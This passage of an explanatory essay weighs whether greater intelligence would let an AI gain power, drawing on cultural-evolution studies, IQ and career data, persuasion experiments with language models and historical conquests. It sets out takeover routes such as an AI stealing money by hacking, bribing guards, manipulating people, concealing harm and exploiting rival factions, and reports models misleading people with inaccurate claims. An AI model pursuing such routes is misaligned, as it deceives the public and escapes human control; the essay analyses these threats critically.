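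Pinker's allies argue that learning from others simply spreads the effort of each discovery over more people. Boyd and colleagues reply that this alone would not make a population any better adapted. Suppose that knowing the right way to hunt is worth 10 points, but working it out takes 3 points of effort, so a person who does it gains 7. The first imitators copy the answer without that effort and gain 10. As imitation spreads, more people copy someone who copied someone else, and more of what they copy is out of date. Imitators keep multiplying until their average gain has also fallen to 7, and the population then does no better than if nobody had imitated anyone. On this argument, culture helps only when people also learn selectively or improve what they copy.

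Some useful customs survive only because people do not reason too much about them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped a step would taste nothing wrong and might conclude it was unnecessary.

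The history of the kayak rudder in West Greenland supports both sides. Hunters there could not fire guns from a kayak because it veered off course when they stopped paddling. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, which did not work very well either. Younger men made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they worked better. Hunters then refined the device for fifty years. Reimer was certainly reasoning about causes, but the decisive improvement was an accident.

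### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should do better at every kind of mental task from an early age. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each child and ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks involved objects, such as tracking a hidden reward, and others involved people, such as following someone's gaze. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

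| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks overall and far outdid them on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire the rest of human thought.

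The result depends heavily on the test of learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials. Without that test, the children's lead on social tasks shrinks, with scores of about 68 percent for the children and 49 percent for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the children had matched them at a quarter of their age. Herrmann and colleagues raise another possibility. Since the children also did better at inferring the cause of a noise, humans may be set apart by an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

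Learning from others is itself a mental ability. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua never learned to speak, but the boy began to copy her food bark. Evidently an animal that lives among people also needs a mind that can absorb what they know. Intelligence is therefore still part of the explanation for human power, though cumulative culture suggests that the most important kind was the ability to learn from other people, not the ability to solve problems alone.

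Cooperation may also have shaped human mental abilities. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that people evolved their skills for teaching, copying and inventing because early hunter-gatherers already lived in large, shifting networks of cooperating camps.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment on whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to place the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things affect the speed. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and weights arranged unevenly can give it a better start.

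The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and each one after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. The researchers also gave each student ten questions about which of two wheels would go faster.

| | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
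| Average score on the ten questions | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The greatest possible speed was about 154, so the chains made roughly 70 percent of the improvement still possible after the first student. The students' understanding did not improve. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels noticeably faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both causes. Those whose theory covered only one cause tended to explore only that cause, and they understood the other one worse than students who had received no theory.

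The French psychologist François Osiurak disagreed with the conclusion. In *The elephant in the room*, he and Reynaud had already argued that researchers had focused so much on teaching and imitation that they had neglected people's ability to reason about physical objects. Osiurak's team then built its own version of the wheel, with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. The team used two longer tests of 24 questions each and also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed, as the team reported in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. In a later paper, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues also disputed the idea that technology advances mainly through blind copying.

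The longer tests are an improvement, because a ten-question quiz can easily miss a small gain. But the students' learning may have been a result of the wheel getting faster rather than the cause. The French students in the 2019 experiment also mostly tried sensible arrangements from the start, so they were not guessing blindly. People can therefore probably improve a tool with only a rough sense of how it works, though that sense spares them many useless attempts. A better reasoner would need fewer attempts but would still have to roll the wheel down the track to measure its speed.

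Derex and Boyd (2015) reached a similar middle position in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, using a computer game in which people, some working with software partners, built virtual objects. Reasoning was important in producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

### Islands, tools and the size of a population

If knowledge builds up through many people learning from one another, larger populations should have more of it. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this using early records of fishing equipment from ten island societies in the Pacific. Islands suit this test because their populations have clear boundaries, and these ten societies had similar marine environments.

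| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

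A society with ten times as many people had, on average, a little less than twice as many kinds of tool. The pattern remains clear without Hawaii, which is much larger than the others. The larger populations also tended to have more complicated tools. But ten societies are a small sample, and a big, rich island may support both more people and more kinds of fishing.

Joseph Henrich had proposed a mechanism in 2004. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilful craftsman. Most fall short, but a few surpass the model through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. In Henrich's model, the average skill changes in each generation by

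−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Skill grows when the total is positive and decays when it is negative. If α is 8 times β, a population needs about 1,700 learners to keep the skill. If α is 9 times β, it needs about 4,500. A society of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

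Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Around 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and they had one of the simplest toolkits that anthropologists have recorded. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones on the island, but few from the last few thousand years. Henrich's explanation for the simple toolkit requires no difference in minds, though Victorian writers had taken the toolkit as proof that the Tasmanians' minds were inferior.

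Critics doubt that Tasmania shows a link between population size and technology. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that the evidence for such a link in the past was weak, partly because nobody knows how many people lived in most places thousands of years ago. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more fat for less work. Environment could also explain much of the difference between toolkits. Mark Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, a harsh environment predicted elaborate tools and population size did not. Collard did find a link with population size among farmers and herders. Henrich and his allies replied that critics should count everyone who exchanges ideas, not only the members of one named group.

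The dispute leaves the Tasmanian case uncertain, and population size is clearly not the only influence on technology. The dispute does less to weaken the broader claim that people depend on knowledge they did not invent. The Polar Inuit are better evidence for that claim.

### Why a machine might follow the same route

If humans became powerful mainly by pooling and accumulating knowledge, then the gap between people and gorillas is a poor guide to what extra intelligence would do by itself. An extremely clever machine without access to human knowledge would be in a position like Franklin's. It might design a good harpoon much faster than his officers could, but it would still have to watch the ice to learn which colours and textures are safe to walk on.

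One commenter on the forum post concludes from this that an AI could differ from humans only in speed, because a species either accumulates culture or does not, and humans already do. But speed could matter a great deal. Another commenter imagines waking for one day each month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to feel overwhelmed after only a few such days.

AI systems are also not cut off as Franklin was, since they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Russell expects a general-purpose AI to have access to "all the knowledge and skills of the human race". One commenter on the forum post suggests that someone with today's methods and computers in 1950 might have achieved little, because there was no internet to learn from. This supports the cultural explanation of power, but it is hardly reassuring, because AI systems can now learn from the internet.

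Machines may also be better than people at passing knowledge on. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, while a company can copy a trained model in minutes. Knowledge stored in a model, such as how to build a kayak, would also survive an epidemic, provided that somebody kept a backup.

Copies are not quite the same as a population, though. In Henrich's model, progress depends on learners who differ from one another, and each tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount as the one before. Derex and Boyd found that large groups did best when their members were only partly connected. A million copies of one model that share everything at once might all pursue the same idea, although their operators could assign them different ones. Much practical knowledge, such as the tricks that Zeiss employees use without noticing, is also missing from anything the copies could read. Even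 a written description may not be enough, since the Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but had lost the ability to build one.

People can also draw on the machines' knowledge. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to writing and print, which also let people use what others have found out. Gorillas could never use human rifles or libraries. Vinding adds that people have concepts for understanding a machine in physical and computational terms, whereas chimpanzees have nothing comparable for understanding human politics. People facing a hostile AI would have their own accumulated knowledge, and probably other AI systems to help them use it. Such a conflict would be less like the one between people and gorillas than like those between groups of people, in which both sides have culture and the cleverer side does not always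 win.

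## Whether intelligence brings power over other people

Researchers know more about contests between people than about contests between species, because psychologists have tested millions of people and followed some of them for decades. They have mostly measured things that often come with power, such as income, a respected occupation or the leadership of a group, and have seldom measured power itself.

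### Test scores and careers

In 2007 the Estonian sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined dozens of studies that had tested people's intelligence and later recorded how successful they became. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) presents the results alongside other researchers' figures for leadership, popularity and negotiation.

The figures are correlations, like Spearman's for school subjects. A correlation of 0.5 means that test scores account for 25 percent (0.5 squared) of the differences between people, but one of 0.2 means only 4 percent. A bet that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people also has the higher income would win half the time if there were no correlation, about 56 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.2, and about 67 percent with 0.5.

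| Outcome | Correlation with test scores | Share of differences accounted for | How often the higher scorer of two comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% |

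Intelligence clearly helps. It predicts people's income about as well as their parents' income does, and twice as well as an outgoing personality does. But its weakest links in the table are with getting other people to like you and to agree to a deal, which both matter a lot for power. The figure for negotiation comes from only five studies with 862 people, and the result of a single negotiation depends partly on chance, which lowers any correlation.

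Strenze discusses three reasons why intelligent people tend to have more successful careers, and thinks all three play a part. They may do their work better, they may come from families that give them other advantages, and universities and employers may select people by their test scores. An AI could benefit from doing the work better, but it has no family to give it advantages, and high test scores would not entitle it to a university place or a job.

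### The people at the top

If intelligence were the main source of power, we might expect the most successful people to be the cleverest. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at the equivalent of an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in wages. The paper concludes that people with extraordinary wages were no "more deserving" than people who earned half as much (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This goes further than the data, since a person can deserve high pay for something other than a test score.

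The economists Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no such levelling off among more than 350,000 men in Finland and a similar number in Norway. In both countries, scores rose most steeply among the highest earners, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö's earlier note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), compares Finland directly with Sweden. The two countries look very similar for the bottom 90% of earners and differ only above that, and Terviö could not explain why.

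The disagreement matters less than it may seem for the claim that intelligence brings power. Even in Finland, the average score among the top 1 percent of earners was only around the 80th percentile. About a fifth of the men who took the test scored higher, and most of them did not become top earners.

Chief executives have more obvious power over other people than high earners do. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used scores from the same kind of Swedish test for 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 had run a company. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Psychologists had also interviewed the men at age 18 and rated them on qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility, and this rating was a better predictor of who became a chief executive.

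When Adams and colleagues combined both measures with height, the typical head of a large company reached the top 5 percent. But for every such chief executive, more than a hundred managers with a better combination did not get a job like that during the seven years of the study. The three traits together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received. Men who inherited the top job in a family firm tended to have lower scores, so family ties could evidently make up for some lack of ability.

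### Leaders too clever for their followers

Some psychologists think a leader can be too intelligent. In 1985 Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model in which people follow a leader only if they can understand him or her, and he put the limit at about 16 IQ points below the leader. In the model, anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. The best IQ for a leader is the one that gives the largest difference between the number of people who can understand the leader and the number of potential critics. The table shows this calculation for a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 16.

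| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Cleverer than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 points |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a model of how leadership varies with intelligence, using middle managers mostly from seven multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how well each manager inspired people and helped them do their work. The ratings rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The model had predicted a peak at about 124, because the managers' subordinates were probably somewhat cleverer than average. The difference between the two peaks is within the margin of error.

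The study had 379 managers, but only 171 of them had intelligence scores, and few of those 171 could have scored far above 120. It also measured what people thought of their managers, not what the managers achieved. Antonakis and colleagues mention research on US presidents in which the two differed. The most brilliant tended to perform better in office, but they had won their elections by the narrowest margins.

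*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) looked for a similar turning point among 48,558 people from four long-running American and British studies and found none. Higher intelligence scores in youth were associated with better results in education, work, health and social life, and allowing for a curve instead of a straight line hardly improved the predictions. This is much stronger evidence than the study of managers, but it concerns how well people's own lives go rather than their power over others. A brilliant person may have a long and prosperous life and still lose an election to someone whom more people understand.

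Simonton's model may not apply to AI, because it assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say. A politician who talks differently to professors and dockers may sound condescending to one group or shallow to the other, but a chatbot can explain the same plan to a million people separately, each at a suitable level.

### Governing a simulated town

From the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how well people used power they already had. He and his colleagues made 48 volunteers, one at a time, mayor of a small simulated town called Lohhausen. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) describes the simulation, which had more than 2,000 variables and compressed ten years of government into ten hours. The mayors could not see everything that was happening, their goals conflicted, and a decision in one area could cause trouble in another.

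Scores on ordinary intelligence tests did not predict who governed well. The better mayors stayed calm under pressure and could switch between analysing details and considering the town as a whole. In this kind of research, people who feel overwhelmed often reflect less, take more risks and stop testing their ideas.

Dörner's famous study had only 48 participants, which gave it only about an even chance of detecting a real correlation of 0.3. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* adds that the pioneers took such results as proof of an ability separate from intelligence, without evidence that their simulations predicted success anywhere else. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the two.

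The link was strongest in the newest kind of test. Dörner and Funke complain that these tests have become much simpler, with tasks such as working out how to use an unfamiliar ticket machine. The link may therefore be stronger partly because the simulations now resemble intelligence tests. Intelligence still seems likely to help people govern a complicated town, though less than it helps them master a ticket machine. However, the people who played mayor in the Lohhausen simulation did not have to win an election or keep a rival from taking the job.

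### Clever countries

Patel's claim that intelligence matters more to countries than to individuals comes from Garett Jones. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent more pay for a person but about 6 percent more income per head for a country. He thinks people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily and choose better policies.

He also uses an idea that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Suppose a product works only if 20 people each do their part correctly. If each of them succeeds 95 percent of the time, 36 percent of the products will work. If each succeeds 99 percent of the time, 82 percent will, so a small improvement in every worker more than doubles the team's output.

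The reasoning is good, but much of the data on national intelligence is poor. The best-known figures come from psychologist Richard Lynn and political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 listed average IQs for 185 countries. They had test results for only 81 and guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. Their figure of 59 for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn had left out many studies with higher scores.

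International school tests such as PISA are much better, and Strenze notes that countries with higher scores on such tests have also had faster economic growth. But good government can produce both good schools and growth. North and South Korea had much the same people and culture when the Allies divided the country in 1945, yet income per head is now roughly thirty times as high in the South. Jones warns that almost every case is an exception to his rules, but an exception this large suggests that a country's institutions can matter far more than the abilities of its people.

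If Jones is right about groups, AI might add most to the power of whole companies and countries that use it widely. That would fit Patel's view that power depends on getting many people to work together.

### Six routes to control

None of these studies explains how a machine would turn intelligence into power. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed six "cognitive superpowers" that could make this possible. The last column of the table adds what each superpower would need from outside the machine.

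| Superpower | How it could lead to control | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | The AI improves itself and acquires the other five | Computers to run on |
| Strategizing | It plans far ahead and outmanoeuvres its opponents | Some means of carrying out the plans |
| Social manipulation | It persuades people to help it or release it | People who will listen and can deliver |
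| Hacking | It takes over computers, money or machinery | Security flaws in systems that control something valuable |
| Technology research | It designs new weapons or means of surveillance | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | It earns money to buy influence and services | Customers, and a way to hold and spend money |

The list is useful because it replaces one vague claim with six that people can investigate separately. Bostrom's answer to the last column is that one superpower can supply what another lacks. An AI that stole money by hacking could pay a laboratory to make what it had designed. The plan would depend on nobody noticing the theft or questioning the order.

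Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, accepts for the sake of argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would dominate the world, but doubts that a machine could become that intelligent by improving itself. He points out that hacking and social manipulation depend partly on prediction, and that better prediction can come from only four things: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, better initial assumptions and better data. Calculation cannot be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits its speed. A system can improve its initial assumptions only by learning from data, and to get new data it has to interact with the world.

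Suppose an AI has to estimate the chance that a guard would take a bribe. One guard in ten would, and 60 percent of corrupt guards complain about their pay, compared with 20 percent of honest ones. This guard complains. Out of 100 guards, 6 would be corrupt and complain, and 18 would be honest and complain, so the chance that this one is corrupt is 6 in 24, or 25 percent. Given only these facts, a superintelligence could not make a better estimate.

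But a more intelligent AI might think of a better question to ask the guard. Benthall also doesn't show how close people already are to his limits, and we may be very far from them. An AI with internet access could collect data and rent faster computers. Benthall grants that how hard these are to get depends on the machine's surroundings, so his argument is strongest against a machine that has only its own thoughts to work with.

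### Testing persuasion

Researchers can test social manipulation on large numbers of people without much danger. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest set of such experiments in *Science* in December 2025, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade on that issue. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

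Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message, and well over a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | About 1.6 points on the 100-point scale |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | About 0.4 points |
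| Extra training for persuasion | Up to 51 percent |
| Better instructions, above all to give plenty of facts and evidence | Up to 27 percent |

The models that put the most information into a conversation were the most persuasive. When the researchers combined the best methods, the model shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at first, but nearly a third of its factual claims were inaccurate. In general, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

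The most interesting result for the power claim is that model size had little effect. Larger models are usually more capable overall, but two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released months apart, differed by about 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. How a company refined a model after its initial training apparently mattered more than the model's size. These models are now old, and much more capable ones may use better methods than presenting many facts.

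People's views of real candidates are harder to change than their opinions on single issues. In a study published in *Nature* at the same time, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points. The models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

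Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in January 2026 that GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

Researchers paid the participants in all of these experiments. Joshua Kalla and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, but that campaigns would find it harder to reach many voters with them because people have to agree to a conversation. This obstacle is smaller for the companies whose chatbots hundreds of millions of people already use.

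In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted more specifically that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They objected that participants in most persuasion tests have nothing at stake. A person can move an opinion slider from 40 to 56 and still refuse to hand over a password or change their vote.

In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them toward a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants went along with Claude about 68 percent of the time and with the human persuaders about 60 percent of the time, and those Claude misled earned less as a result.

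That counts somewhat against the prediction, because the participants acted against their own interest. But the stakes were small, the human persuaders were not professionals, and the participants thought they were choosing the right answer. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk large numbers of people into something they know will ruin them. An ambitious AI might not need to, because it could hide the harm from them, as swindlers do.

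### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, argued in a 2020 essay that tiny groups have taken over large states before. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque used a few ships and at most a few thousand men to seize ports that dominated trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo thinks these men had only a moderate advantage in technology and experience, and that an AI might not need a larger one.

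The usual reply is that the conquerors owed much of their success to other people and to disease. The historian Matthew Restall stresses both in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). At the final siege of the Aztec capital, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already swept through the city and killed the emperor. Pizarro arrived near the end of an Inca civil war, which had broken out after an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the ruler and his heir.

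Kokotajlo included Albuquerque partly to answer the point about disease, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. The example does answer it, but Albuquerque's conquests were also much smaller. He took harbours that his ships could defend and left the great inland states alone, and his attacks on Calicut and Aden failed.

Needing allies might not keep an AI from gaining power. Cortés won partly because he found out who hated the Aztecs, with the help of Malintzin, an enslaved woman who translated for him. The Tlaxcalans, who fought alongside him, had good reasons of their own, but they and their neighbours ended up under Spanish rule. An AI that wanted power might likewise offer its services to one side in an existing quarrel, without needing an interpreter.

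We also remember the successful expeditions better than the failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida to conquer it with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of the men survived. Nor is there any reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. The conquests are evidence that a small group can sometimes gain enormous power through weapons, alliances and luck, but they don't show how far greater intelligence could make up for a lack of these.

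### Beyond the human range

The people in all these studies differ much less from one another than a superintelligence would differ from any of them. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points because nearly all of them are tall, but a man of average height would still find it hard to join them. Similarly, the link between intelligence and power could be weak within the human range but strong over a much wider one.

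Extending the human figures to forecast a superintelligence's earnings gives absurd results. At a correlation of 0.2, someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would on average be only two standard deviations above average in income, about the level of the best-paid person in a group of 44. The Swedish plateau can't be used instead, because it shows how intelligent people are at each level of income, and a forecast needs to know how much people earn at each level of intelligence. Terviö estimated that second relationship for Finland and found that earnings rose more steeply near the top of the test scores. Extending that curve instead of a straight line would give larger and larger gains. Researchers can't choose between the line and the curve by testing more people, because nobody alive is anywhere near ten standard deviations above average.

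An AI would also differ from people in ways that intelligence tests don't measure. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas each person in Strenze's data could attend only one meeting at a time. But the people in the Swedish data could vote, own property and sign contracts whatever their intelligence, and an AI can do these things only if people let it or if it deceives them.

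## What thinking alone cannot supply

Even an AI with a vote, a bank account and the right to sign contracts might need a fact that nobody has measured, or have to wait for an experiment to finish. Kelly, the technology writer who listed the assumptions behind the fear of a machine takeover, uses the word "thinkism" for the habit of ignoring these limits and assuming that progress is slow mainly because nobody is thinking well enough. He argues, for example, that no mind could find out how to stop ageing just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments on cells, animals and people, and those take years.

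Existing papers sometimes contain an answer nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested giving them fish oil, and a small trial three years later had encouraging results. An AI that has read everything could presumably find many more such connections. But doctors still had to try Swanson's idea on patients to find out whether it worked.

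### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story about how much a good enough mind could learn from very little data. In its world the average person has an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern timed for the Earth. Over about seven weeks this produces 4,194,304 ones and zeros. After years of work, one group of physicists thinks the message is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and fits their theory, and after a few more pictures they understand much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders think far more slowly than people do and never suspect how much people have understood.

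Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein wasted nearly all the information he had. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepts that the available data limit what intelligence can infer. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can on average rule out no more than half of what an observer still thinks possible. Ten bits could therefore pick out one theory from 1,024 equally likely ones, and 20 bits could pick out one from about a million. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, so by this count people waste an extraordinary amount of data.

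The count gives only an upper limit, though, because a bit can't help anyone choose between two theories that both predict it. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal considers two 100-gram apples falling side by side, half a metre apart. They attract each other, but in ten seconds the attraction would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre. (titotal puts it at a tenth of that, apparently after forgetting to divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On film the apples fall in parallel, which looks like evidence that objects don't attract each other. To reach Newton's explanation, the AI would have to imagine an object outside the picture about 60 trillion trillion times as heavy as an apple, when it could more simply suppose that things fall.

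People established the real laws of gravity with equipment built for the purpose. In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls with a delicately hung rod, which he shielded from draughts. Astronomers needed long records of Mercury's orbit to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, because the orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by only about a hundredth of a degree in a century. titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, asks how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. Nobody had programmed general relativity into either picture, so nobody could deduce it from them.

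Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a programmer could write general relativity in less than a kilobyte, so a mind that tried every short program would soon find it. That fairly defends what he wrote, which was only that the AI would consider the theory. titotal is mostly attacking a stronger claim, that the AI would have good reason to believe it. The difference matters in engineering. Clocks on GPS satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, and a navigation system that didn't allow for this would soon direct drivers to the wrong town. An AI considering both Newtonian gravity and general relativity could find out which is right by putting a clock in orbit, but that would require a rocket as well as reasoning.

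The end of the story supports titotal more than Yudkowsky may have intended. The humans persuade the senders to give them internet access, which they use to read the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments they could never have done themselves. Then they pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials that arrive in the post. Although they are vastly cleverer than the senders, they still use the senders' data, money and labour.

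### The 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of how much thinking can add without new data. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 the mathematics existed and astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit, so a lack of telescopes would not explain a failure.

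The first attempts have mostly failed, the journalist Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"). Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of several clues that had led physicists to their discoveries. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea that won Einstein his Nobel Prize, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics books.

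It is also hard to keep later information out of a model's training data. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was meant to contain no information from after 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because libraries misdate books and modern material gets mixed in with old. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes how to look for such leaks by asking a model about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and checking whether it has information about any after its cutoff date. A model that passed Hassabis's test would need careful checking for leaks, since one modern footnote about curved space could reveal the answer.

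Failures by small models trained on old books are weak evidence of what a leading model could do. An experiment by the MIT economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues is more worrying for believers, because the model had plenty of data. They trained it on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It learned something about orbits, Zhang reports, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity its answers implied, they found a different wrong law for each system.

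Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that this kind of failure is built into language models. Zahavy says that Einstein had to invent his starting assumptions, because he had too few observations to generalise from and could not deduce the assumptions when they were themselves the premises. Zahavy thinks language models can't do this, although they might well do the mathematics that follows.

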